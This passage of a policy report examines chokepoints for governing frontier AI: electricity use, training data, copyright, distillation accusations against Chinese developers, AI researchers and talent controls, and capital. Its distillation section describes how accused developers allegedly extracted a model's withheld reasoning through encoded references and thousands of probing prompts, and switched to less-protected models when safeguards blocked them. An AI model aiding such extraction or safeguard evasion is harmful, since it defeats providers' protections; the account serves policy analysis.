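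The main objection to using power for monitoring is that utilities, like satellites, cannot distinguish training from other computing. Epoch AI warns that a large data center may run many workloads at once. A huge training run might cause recognizable swings in demand, because thousands of chips pause together to exchange results, but the operator could smooth these out with batteries or hide them among other workloads. ERCOT's survey doesn't identify training either, since none of its nine sections covers chips or what they compute.

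The objection is correct, but electricity use still limits how much training a site could have done. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, then one kilowatt-hour pays for

4 × 10^14 × 3,600 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 10^18 FLOP

A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 500 gigawatt-hours at that rate, though Epoch AI estimates that the actual run took 310. Even on the lower figure, a site that used 50 gigawatt-hours in a year could not have done the run unless its chips were more than six times as efficient as xAI's. The regulator would have to update the calculation as chips improve, and add together the electricity use of any sites that a developer had linked.

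So power records can rule out a frontier training run at a small site, but they can't show that a large site is doing one. New Carlisle uses enough electricity for several such runs a year, though Anthropic could be using all of it to answer users. An inspector would need the chip-hour accounting described earlier to determine how the site's computing is divided between training and answering users.

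## Training data

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 32 trillion tokens, which would take up about 130 terabytes at four bytes each and fit on half a dozen large hard drives. Satellites could not detect such a collection, and a developer that has one can reuse it for years whatever its suppliers do. Data is still a critical requirement in Strange's sense, because nobody can train a model without it. Some kinds are also getting more expensive.

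### Five kinds of data

| Kind | Who supplies it | How scarce it is | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes copies of billions of web pages, and developers' own crawlers | Plentiful, but developers have already used much of the best | Licensed text, repetition, synthetic data |
| Licensed archives | Owners such as News Corp and Reddit | Each archive has one owner | Similar archives, copies already on the web |
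| Expert-written examples | Companies such as Surge AI, Scale AI and Mercor, or experts whom the developer hires | Depends on experts' time and pay | Another seller, or answers from a stronger model |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks with automatic checking | Developers, startups, public collections of code and maths problems | Common in maths and coding, rare where a program cannot judge the answer | Tasks that a model writes, or a model as the judge |
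| Synthetic data | The developer's own models, or a competitor's | Depends on compute and on how good the source model is | Another model |

Mulani (2025), in *An Evolving AI Supply Chain*, expects scarcity and complicated licences to make good data more expensive, and warns against relying too heavily on synthetic data. One danger is that a model trained on another model's answers also learns that model's mistakes, so developers have to filter the answers first.

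Filtering is easiest where a program can check the result. In a coding task, for example, the program can run the model's code against a set of tests. One task can produce a lot of training data, because the model tries it many times. With 100,000 tasks, 64 attempts at each and 5,000 tokens per attempt, a developer would get

100,000 × 64 × 5,000 = 3.2 × 10^10 tokens

or 32 billion tokens that nobody had to find on the web. Tasks do wear out. Once the model passes nearly every time it has little left to learn from them, and the developer needs harder ones.

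Data usually does not qualify as a governable chokepoint, as the low ratings from Sastry and colleagues suggest. A seller that withdraws a dataset cannot recover the copies, and any number of developers can train on the same file at once. A dataset's size also reveals little about its value. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that further trained a large Alibaba model on just 10,750 examples, built from about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1. A regulator can set a meaningful limit on chip-hours, but a limit on tokens would miss small, valuable datasets like this one and restrict many large, worthless ones.

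### When public text runs short

Epoch AI has pushed back its forecast of when developers will run out of public text written by people. In October 2022 it expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. In June 2024 it estimated the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens and expected the largest training datasets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032. It changed the forecast mainly because developers had learned to filter ordinary web pages well enough to use them, and because repeating the same text a few times turned out to do little harm.

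V4-Pro's dataset is about a ninth of that stock. Under a common rule of thumb, the best number of training tokens grows with the square root of compute, so a fivefold yearly increase in compute calls for about 2.2 times as many tokens. Starting from 32 trillion, a developer would reach 300 trillion in

log(300 ÷ 32) ÷ log(2.2) ≈ 2.8 years

or around 2029. Other developers may already use more text than DeepSeek, which would bring the date forward. But the calculation also assumes that all the extra compute goes into pre-training, and developers now spend much more of it on reinforcement learning, where the model writes most of its own training text. A shortage of web text would therefore probably slow progress less than the 2022 forecast implied, at least in subjects where a program can check the answers.

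### Companies that sell expert work

As web text has become less of an advantage, developers have spent more on experts and training tasks. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on simulated environments for reinforcement learning. Only a few companies supply such experts and tasks on a large scale, so they may be a chokepoint.

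If a government shut down one seller of expert-written training data, it would delay developers by perhaps a few months. The doctors, lawyers and programmers who write the examples are mostly contractors who can work for another seller or for the developer itself. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, then one of the largest sellers, for about $14 billion. Competitors did not want Meta to learn what they were training their models to do. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's biggest customer, planned to leave, and OpenAI also wound down its work with the company. Google and OpenAI both kept releasing frontier models.

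These companies might be more useful for monitoring. A large order for tasks in virology or hacking would show what a developer wanted its next model to be good at, which chip counts and electricity bills can't show. A developer could hide this by writing the tasks itself.

### Copyright

Copyright owners can go to court over training data without waiting for a new AI law. The main decisions of 2025 all came from courts of first instance:

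- In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (February), an American court found that Ross had infringed copyright by using legal summaries to build a competing search tool. Ross had closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, but it was a small company and its tool was not a frontier model.
- In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June), an American judge held that training on books was fair use, meaning that it did not require permission, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not.
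- In *Kadrey v. Meta* (June), another judge in the same court ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown that its models harmed the market for their books. He added that in many other cases training without permission would be illegal.
- In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (November), Getty mostly lost in London. It had dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain.
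- In *GEMA v. OpenAI* (November), a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorized song lyrics, and ordered the company to stop storing and reproducing them.

None of these decisions stopped a frontier training run. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle the *Bartz* case. The total was three times Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of the Grok 4 training run, but Anthropic had raised $13 billion from investors the same month. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not its models. A company without rich investors might well have failed, so copyright may limit who can afford to compete more than it limits the leading companies.

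American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, and a judge might decide that a model is one. But the order would come years after the training, at the request of a copyright owner with no particular interest in AI safety. Developers can also choose to train in a country with looser rules, such as Japan, where copyright law allows most copying for data analysis.

### Accusations of distillation

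In distillation, a developer collects answers from a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model to imitate them. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, and Anthropic does not offer its Claude models in China.

OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a US House committee on 12 February 2026. Its memo said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used intermediaries to hide where their requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect answers automatically, according to The News. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September,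 extended the accusations to seven. The company alleges these numbers of exchanges with Claude:

| Developer | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
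| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count; allegedly ran a resale service through a shell company |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count; allegedly bought other users' transcripts |

The September figures total about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February figure, though the periods differ and better detection could explain part of the increase. Anthropic linked one group of nearly 5,000 accounts to Alibaba, 5,380 to Moonshot, more than 1,500 to Xiaomi and 273 to Zhipu. The accounts typically belonged to resellers, who opened them with false identities and stolen cards.

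Most of the campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning, the steps a model writes out before its answer, because a student model learns more from the steps than from the result alone. Anthropic withholds the full reasoning and sends the customer a coded reference to it, so that Claude can continue that reasoning in the next request. According to the September report, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. Another developer, which the report does not name, tried more than 12,000 prompts to see which would reveal the reasoning, then used the successful ones on a larger scale.

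Claude's answers also replaced some of the expert work described above. Anthropic says Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solve them and grade other models' answers. It also says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, passed off its answers as coming from their own models and kept them for training.

The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated and widened the charges on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named six companies and called distillation the core of their strategy. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless the next day. It said distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also use on Chinese models, and accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect private business, according to The National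 Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to AP, according to its article *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. Moonshot had told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model improved because of a new architecture, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

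### What the accusations leave unproven

Chinese developers very likely collected answers from American models on a large scale. Anthropic says it traced accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and that other details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Google has reported similar attempts on its Gemini models, as Just Security notes. The Reuters investigation, which drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, found researchers, including some at Alibaba, openly describing the practice. Those documents show that distillation is common in China, but they do not confirm the use of fraudulent accounts. The evidence for those accounts comes mostly from the American companies' own records, and the companies compete with the developers they accuse.

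The agencies' advisory adds less than their standing might suggest, because some of its details don't fit other accounts. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and R1 had come out in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the advisory does not say so. It also says that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5, but the attempt on Fable that Anthropic describes was by Zhipu and failed.

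It is harder to tell how much the answers helped. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several. Anthropic can count the requests it received but cannot see how the developers used the answers. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers and comparing the results. Only the accused companies have the data to do that, and they have no reason to publish it.

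The quantities are consistent with a real but limited role. If each of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 usable tokens, the total would be about 300 billion tokens, or 1% of V4-Pro's training data. That is far too little for pre-training but a very large amount for post-training.

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because doing it at scale takes advanced chips. The same numbers cast some doubt on this. Training a model with V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters on those tokens would take

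6 × (49 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 9 × 10^22 FLOP

At the rate per chip used earlier, 1,000 chips could do it in under three days. Reinforcement learning with Claude as the judge would take more compute. Chip controls can stop a developer from pre-training a good student model, but once the developer has one, they hardly limit how much that model can learn from a teacher's answers.

### The provider as gatekeeper

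A company that sells access to a model has far more control over the model's answers than a publisher has over a book that is already on the web. The company produces each answer on request, so it can count the answers, see which account received them and refuse further requests. Anthropic now requires proof of identity from suspicious accounts. It also prevents new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which is a common way to extract Claude's reasoning.

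These defenses may already be working. Zhipu missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to one unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The source expects the new limits on rented chips to cause further delay. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation affects post-training first, while losing rented chips would hurt the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. If Chan is right, the safeguards should mostly delay updates to existing models. But Zhipu released such an update, GLM-5.4, three days before the report appeared, so the delay to GLM-5.5 is, for now, weak evidence that the safeguards work.

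Developers can also get around a provider's controls in several ways. When Anthropic's safeguards spoiled Zhipu's attempt to learn hacking skills from Fable, Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's top model because they thought those had weaker protection. Developers can also distill open-weight models without permission, and one of the models on the agencies' list for Moonshot, GPT-oss-20b, is open-weight. Saved answers can be copied and resold like any other data, and the provider can't recall them. SenseTime allegedly bought such transcripts from resellers. A provider can therefore slow the supply of new answers from its best model, but this limits developers only if its competitors guard their best models about as well.

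The first of the six questions raises a bigger problem for governing the frontier by blocking distillation. A developer that leads the field has no stronger model to copy, so it does not need distillation. Blocking it can hold back companies that are catching up, but it would not affect OpenAI or Anthropic.

Governments have little direct control over distillation. Reuters describes it as not illegal, and American copyright law protects only human authorship, so a provider probably cannot claim copyright in its model's answers and has to rely on its contracts. US officials have threatened sanctions for cases that amount to theft of intellectual property. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October 2026, they had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation. The September advisory recommended, but did not require,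 that American companies share information and subtly worsen their answers to suspected distillers.

That gives a private company a power that governments normally exercise under public rules. A provider that misidentifies a customer could give a legitimate researcher worse answers without saying so. It also has a commercial reason to define distillation broadly, since its terms restrict American competitors as well as Chinese ones. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that the same companies face accusations of training on other people's work without permission. To catch distillers, a provider also has to examine its customers' conversations. In the requests that Moonshot allegedly forwarded, Anthropic found surveillance data from Chengdu and working login details for several major Chinese companies. The people who sent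 those requests thought they were using a Chinese model.

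## Researchers and engineers

Frontier training depends on researchers who decide what to train and how, engineers who keep very large clusters running, and process engineers who get chip factories to produce working chips. Some of this know-how is held by very few people, and a company cannot take back what a departing researcher knows. These workers' rights also limit what a lawful authority can do to control this know-how.

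### Counting the people

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 credited contributors across six models, including 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 199 for DeepSeek-V3. They rounded this total up because Anthropic and xAI don't publish comparable lists. Companies also differ in whom they credit, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

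The core group is smaller, probably in the hundreds. In 2025 David Luan, then the head of Amazon's AGI lab, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a giant compute budget to develop a frontier model. That was one executive's opinion, but people who hire for these jobs commonly say something similar.

Nobody seems to have counted the cluster engineers separately. Meta's paper on Llama 3, a 2024 model, shows why developers need them. Training on 16,384 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop every

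(54 × 24 ÷ 419) × (16,384 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 0.5 hours

Each time a machine fails during training, someone (or software that someone wrote) has to find the fault, replace the machine and restart from a saved copy of the model.

Scher and colleagues count 896,000 employees at ten hardware companies, including TSMC, ASML and Nvidia. More than half work for Samsung and Huawei, which also make phones. There may be only a few thousand crucial researchers.

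Counts by country usually rely on NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, tracks where its authors took their first degrees and where they work now. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* and The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* give the main results:

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
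| Authors tracked | 3,153 of 9,617 | 10,280 of 25,677 |
| Share working in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Share working in the United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Authors with a first degree from China who work there | 57% | 69% |
| Authors with a first degree from the United States who work there | about 90% | about 90% |

Only 34% of the authors working in the United States took their first degree there, compared with 97% in China. American AI research therefore depends on immigration in a way that Chinese research doesn't.

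The study leaves out 60% of the 2025 authors because it includes only people with detailed public profiles, who may not be typical. A separate count by The Economist, which VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu* summarizes, found that 51% of a smaller sample came from China. This is close to Carnegie's 57%, so the broad picture looks sound. But both counts give a student with one accepted paper the same weight as someone who designs frontier training runs, and many of the people who design those runs no longer publish.

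Company records are more relevant, though there are few of them. *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, 2026), a study for the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, examined the 356 people named as authors on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose careers could be traced, 53.5% had never worked or studied outside China, which suggests that DeepSeek depends little on American universities. But only 10 of the 31 people named on all seven papers were in that 53.5%, so DeepSeek's core team may have more foreign experience than the rest.

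### Why hiring takes time

Published papers describe what worked, but much of the skill is knowing what to try next when a training run goes wrong. People can learn this only by working on large runs, and only a few companies have enough chips for those. A university can't give its students 100,000 chips to practise on. Engineers in chip factories also have to learn on the job, because they improve yield by adjusting hundreds of steps on their own machines.

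Pay reflects this scarcity. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) reports packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more for the most sought-after researchers. Meta already had money and one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips, but in mid-2025, after its Llama 4 model disappointed, it made some of the largest offers. It hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new lab, and made Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, the lab's chief scientist. At least two recruits went back to OpenAI within weeks. Meta released the lab's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after the main round of hiring.

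A rich company can acquire the know-how it lacks in under a year, but only by hiring people from competitors. Meta's offers didn't increase the number of people who could train a frontier model, at least not immediately. If a government could somehow stop one company from hiring experienced staff, that company would have to train its own, which would take much longer.

In practice, people constantly carry know-how between organizations and countries. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, then founded Moonshot in China in 2023. Former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati started Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, and several of her co-founders returned to OpenAI less than a year later. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that because of this turnover, every frontier developer is absorbing new people while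 losing knowledge of how its own systems work.

The clearest example of a skills shortage in chip factories is in Arizona. In July 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first plant there from 2024 to 2025 because it lacked people with the skills to install the equipment, although it had the money, the machines and the support of the American government. It sent experienced technicians from Taiwan and started production in late 2024. Few companies could have done the same, because few have a second workforce that already knows the process.

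### Engineers who changed sides

Liang Mong-song probably made the most consequential move between chipmakers. He left a senior research job at TSMC in 2009 and joined Samsung in 2011, and Samsung then caught up with TSMC in a new type of transistor. TSMC sued, and Taiwan's courts barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, but by then Samsung was already mass-producing chips with the new transistor. He became co-chief executive of SMIC in 2017. In a 2020 letter threatening to resign, he wrote that his team had developed processes from 28 to 7 nanometres in about three years, work that usually takes a decade. He had an interest in stressing his own importance, and he credited more than 2,000 engineers in the same letter.

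Taiwan has since made such moves riskier. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three people under a national security law that covers key technologies, accusing them of stealing secrets of TSMC's 2-nanometre process. One of them had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chipmaking equipment, and prosecutors said he wanted to help his new employer win orders from TSMC. That November TSMC sued Lo Wei-jen, a senior vice president who had retired and joined Intel. Intel denied receiving any secrets. Neither Tokyo Electron nor Intel is Chinese, so disputes over staff can divide even governments that cooperate on export controls.

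South Korean cases mostly involve the Chinese memory maker CXMT. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing DRAM technology to CXMT. Prosecutors charged ten more people in December and alleged that one engineer had copied out hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand. Blocking file transfers does not prevent this kind of copying. If the allegations are true, CXMT kept the benefit regardless of what happened to the people who supplied the technology.

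Trade-secret law also has limits. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that confidentiality agreements can protect specific information but not the general expertise people take to a new job. For example, a court can punish an engineer for copying a recipe but can't easily stop them from using their experience to recognize that a new employer's recipe will fail.

### The US-persons rule

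The United States tried to withdraw expertise directly in October 2022, when it required its citizens and residents to get a licence before helping advanced Chinese chip factories. According to K&L Gates' *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022), they needed a licence even to ship or service equipment that American export law did not otherwise cover. Fortune (2022) described the rule as the first time export controls on China had applied to people, and cited an estimate that it could affect hundreds of executives and professionals.

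Companies reacted within days:

- American toolmakers withdrew support staff from SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, China's main maker of flash storage, according to The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren’t going to work the same* (2022).
- YMTC asked its American employees to resign, according to Fudzilla. Its chief executive, Simon Yang, who held an American passport, had stepped down shortly before.
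- Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, told its American staff to stop development work.

The effect on output is much less clear. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that one analyst halved his forecast for SMIC's 2023 growth. SMIC's revenue fell that year, but so did TSMC's, and by August 2023 SMIC was making a 7-nanometre phone processor for Huawei. The United States restricted equipment at the same time, so nobody can isolate the effect of losing the staff. The rule probably hurt most in the first months, before Chinese engineers had taken over the work.

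The rule also made some people choose between their job and their American citizenship. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, had been an American citizen, but by 2025 the company's annual report listed him as Chinese. The rule no longer applies to someone who gives up American citizenship and lives in China. In 2023 Washington exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or allied countries. Those companies have to follow export law anyway, and the exemption left the restriction mainly on Americans employed by Chinese companies.

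### Visas and exit permits

A government can also control which foreign researchers and engineers enter the country. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for one year, on new H-1B visas, the usual work visa for skilled staff, for workers who were abroad. If the fee had applied to all 5,000 technical staff in Scher and colleagues' estimate, the total would have been $500 million, about the cost of the Grok 4 training run. Frontier developers can afford this, but a university or small startup might not hire the person. A rule that took effect in February 2026 gave higher-paid jobs better odds in the annual visa lottery, which should help AI companies.

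China is trying to keep AI talent from leaving. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* notes that officials chose people for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. By late September the requirement also covered the spouses and children of some executives, even for short trips, according to Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk reports that separate rules, in force since 15 September, allow exit bans on citizens who break export-control or technology-transfer laws in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security.

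One reason for the concern was Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion, but Beijing ordered the companies to undo the deal and reportedly barred two co-founders from leaving China.

These measures show that a determined state can identify its key people and keep them from leaving. They may also hurt recruitment. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, said in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that returns to China now looked like "one way journeys". The restrictions give young engineers who expect to need a permit later a good reason to leave now, and give Chinese researchers in California a good reason to stay there.

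### Tracking researchers under an agreement

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead an agreement that stops the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at every cognitive task. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. It would also restrict research into better training methods, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. An international body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must prohibit. Medical diagnosis and other narrow applications would stay legal.

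The argument for restricting research is that a limit on compute doesn't hold still. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to a third each year, then after five years a run at the limit would match one that now takes

3^5 × 10^24 ≈ 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP

or about half of Grok 4's training compute. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of this improvement that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, so five years might be optimistic.

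To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in some organizations. Whistleblowers would get protection and asylum. Scher and colleagues also suggest paying researchers to do other work, as an international centre did for Soviet weapons scientists from 1994. They think tracking researchers is feasible because few people work at the frontier. Barnett adds that a secret programme would struggle to recruit top researchers without anyone noticing.

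The plan is weakest against discoveries that need few people. Scher and colleagues concede that a handful of researchers with ordinary hardware could develop a different approach to AI undetected. Researchers could also move to countries that refuse to take part. Both problems are smaller for a compute limit, because a large cluster is hard to hide or move.

### Rights, nationality and the risk of helping a rival

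Limits on research would restrict what people may study, discuss and publish. In the United States, courts have never settled whether such limits are constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Governments also did most nuclear weapons research from the start, whereas private companies and universities around the world already do AI research. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea and defend it only because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction. Someone who considers that risk remote would have little reason to accept the plan.

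Measures aimed at Chinese technology also tend to affect people of Chinese origin. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes visa delays, searches of electronic devices and prosecutions that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the American government. The Institute for China-America Studies (ICAS) cites a separate survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in which 61% had considered leaving the United States.

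Researchers who consider leaving don't always leave, though. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 leading AI researchers from China who were at American institutions in 2019, and 87 were still at one in 2025. With a sample this small, the true share who stayed could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 92%, but even at the low end, most stayed. Only ten had gone to Chinese institutions, but they included two startup founders and two leaders at large technology companies, so a few departures can matter a lot.

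The bigger loss to the United States may be researchers who never come. In Carnegie's data, the share of Chinese-trained authors who work in China rose by 12 percentage points in three years. American policy can't explain all of that rise, because Chinese companies now offer frontier work too. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* found Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou recruiting graduates of American universities from booths at NeurIPS. A visa policy meant to protect American know-how could therefore strengthen China. Attracting researchers looks more promising for the United States than trying to deny them to China.

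### Replacing researchers with compute

AI may reduce the need for some of these people. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced an "automated research intern", a system that can complete well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Both companies measured their own systems, and Anthropic used its own models to do the rating. Humans still supervise the work Claude leads, and OpenAI says people still set its research priorities.

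Other evidence suggests that agents are much better at engineering than at judgment. Help Net Security reported that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle the matter, and newer models have come out since. For now, AI probably reduces a developer's need for engineers more than its dependence on the few hundred people who choose what to try.

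Further automation would replace salaries with chips. A model with V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters does about 10^11 operations for each token it writes. An agent writing 100 tokens a second would then need 10^13 FLOP per second. If a chip sustained 10^14 on this work, well below the rate assumed for training, 1,000 chips could run

1,000 × 10^14 ÷ 10^13 = 10,000 agents

or two for every person on the technical staff of the leading AI companies. Larger models would need more, and so would reading long documents. The agents would also need chips to test their ideas, probably far more than they need for writing. A developer with good agents and few chips would soon have a long queue of experiments.

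Barnett warns that limits on human researchers would become far less effective if AI could do their work, because a government can't interview or relocate an AI agent as it can a person. Chip controls would matter more, as each additional chip could supply research labour as well as arithmetic. But a developer that employs 50 people instead of 1,000 would have far fewer who might report a dangerous or illegal training run.

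## Why the method fits civilian firms poorly

Joe Strange wrote his scheme for military officers with a mission to defeat an opponent and the weapons to do it. AI developers are companies subject to law, with rights that courts will enforce. They share their suppliers with millions of other users, and some of them sell to the armed forces. Strange's terms still describe what such a company needs, but a regulator who looks for the most vulnerable of those needs and attacks it will often choose the wrong tool.

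### Regulating the company directly

A commander who wants an enemy garrison to stop firing has to take away something it needs. But a government can order a company on its territory to report a training run, stop it or admit inspectors, and can fine the company for refusing, even if no supplier has a monopoly.

The European Commission has had such powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, under the EU AI Act. It can demand documents, test a model and order the developer to reduce a risk. As a last resort it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be

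3% × $50 billion = $1.5 billion

But models that were on the European market before August 2025, such as Grok 4, have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission also can't stop anyone from training a model in Indiana. It can only keep the model from European customers, which matters less to a developer that earns little in Europe.

Illinois has passed a law on audits of AI developers. An auditor with access to a company's records could see how it divides its chips between training and answering users.

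Chokepoints matter most when a government lacks jurisdiction over the developer and the developer's own government won't cooperate. The US government cannot order DeepSeek to disclose its records, so it restricts what Nvidia may sell. For domestic companies, supply-chain records are more useful for checking what the companies report.

### Requirements that everyone shares

A military planner can count damage to the enemy's wider economy as a gain, although the laws of war limit the harm an attacker may do to civilians. A regulator has to treat wider economic damage as a harm, because it falls mostly on the country's own citizens and allies.

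The example cluster of 100,000 chips is about half a percent of the AI chips shipped by late 2025. If a government could only cut the supply of computing power across the board, then for every chip it took from that cluster it would take

(100% − 0.5%) ÷ 0.5% = 199

chips from other users. Very few of those would be training a frontier model.

Even a precise cut would affect many others, because developers train models and serve customers on the same kinds of chips, often in the same buildings. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 a year, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. If a government shut down Anthropic's data centers to stop one training run, all those customers could lose service. Where the government has jurisdiction, it would do far less harm by ordering the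 company to stop the run and leaving the chips on.

### Investors, customers and contracts

A developer can run short of chips because its shareholders lose confidence, a risk an army does not face with ammunition. Capital would be a chokepoint if only a few investors could supply enough of it.

The cost of training clearly isn't a barrier for the richest companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. That would pay for nearly 1,500 training runs at Grok 4's estimated cost, although much of it goes to buildings and to chips for other work. Google and Meta can pay for their models out of advertising profits.

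Anthropic has to raise money from others. In November 2026 it sold shares to the public in an $81.3 billion offering, the largest on record, and seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion worth. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) lists them:

- Google and Nvidia, $10 billion each
- AMD, $2.5 billion
- Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron, $1 billion each
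- TSMC's investment arm, $500 million

This private sale scores about 3,100 on the concentration index, or highly concentrated. But the seven companies supplied only 24% of the combined total, so the score exaggerates their importance. Their shares also generally carry no votes. They have much more influence as suppliers, because they provide Anthropic with cloud capacity or make chips, memory and processors it needs. A government that could direct Nvidia or TSMC would have little reason to use the company's shareholding.

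Anthropic also needs money to keep coming in. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) puts the company's committed infrastructure spending at $900.9 billion. The two share sales raised about $104.8 billion after expenses, less than an eighth of that. The commitments equal about 11 years of revenue at October's annual rate of $81 billion. If growth stalled and investors lost interest, Anthropic might have to abandon some of its planned data centers. That makes capital a possible vulnerability, but a market crash would hit every developer that relies on outside money, and no authority could use a crash to stop a particular training run.

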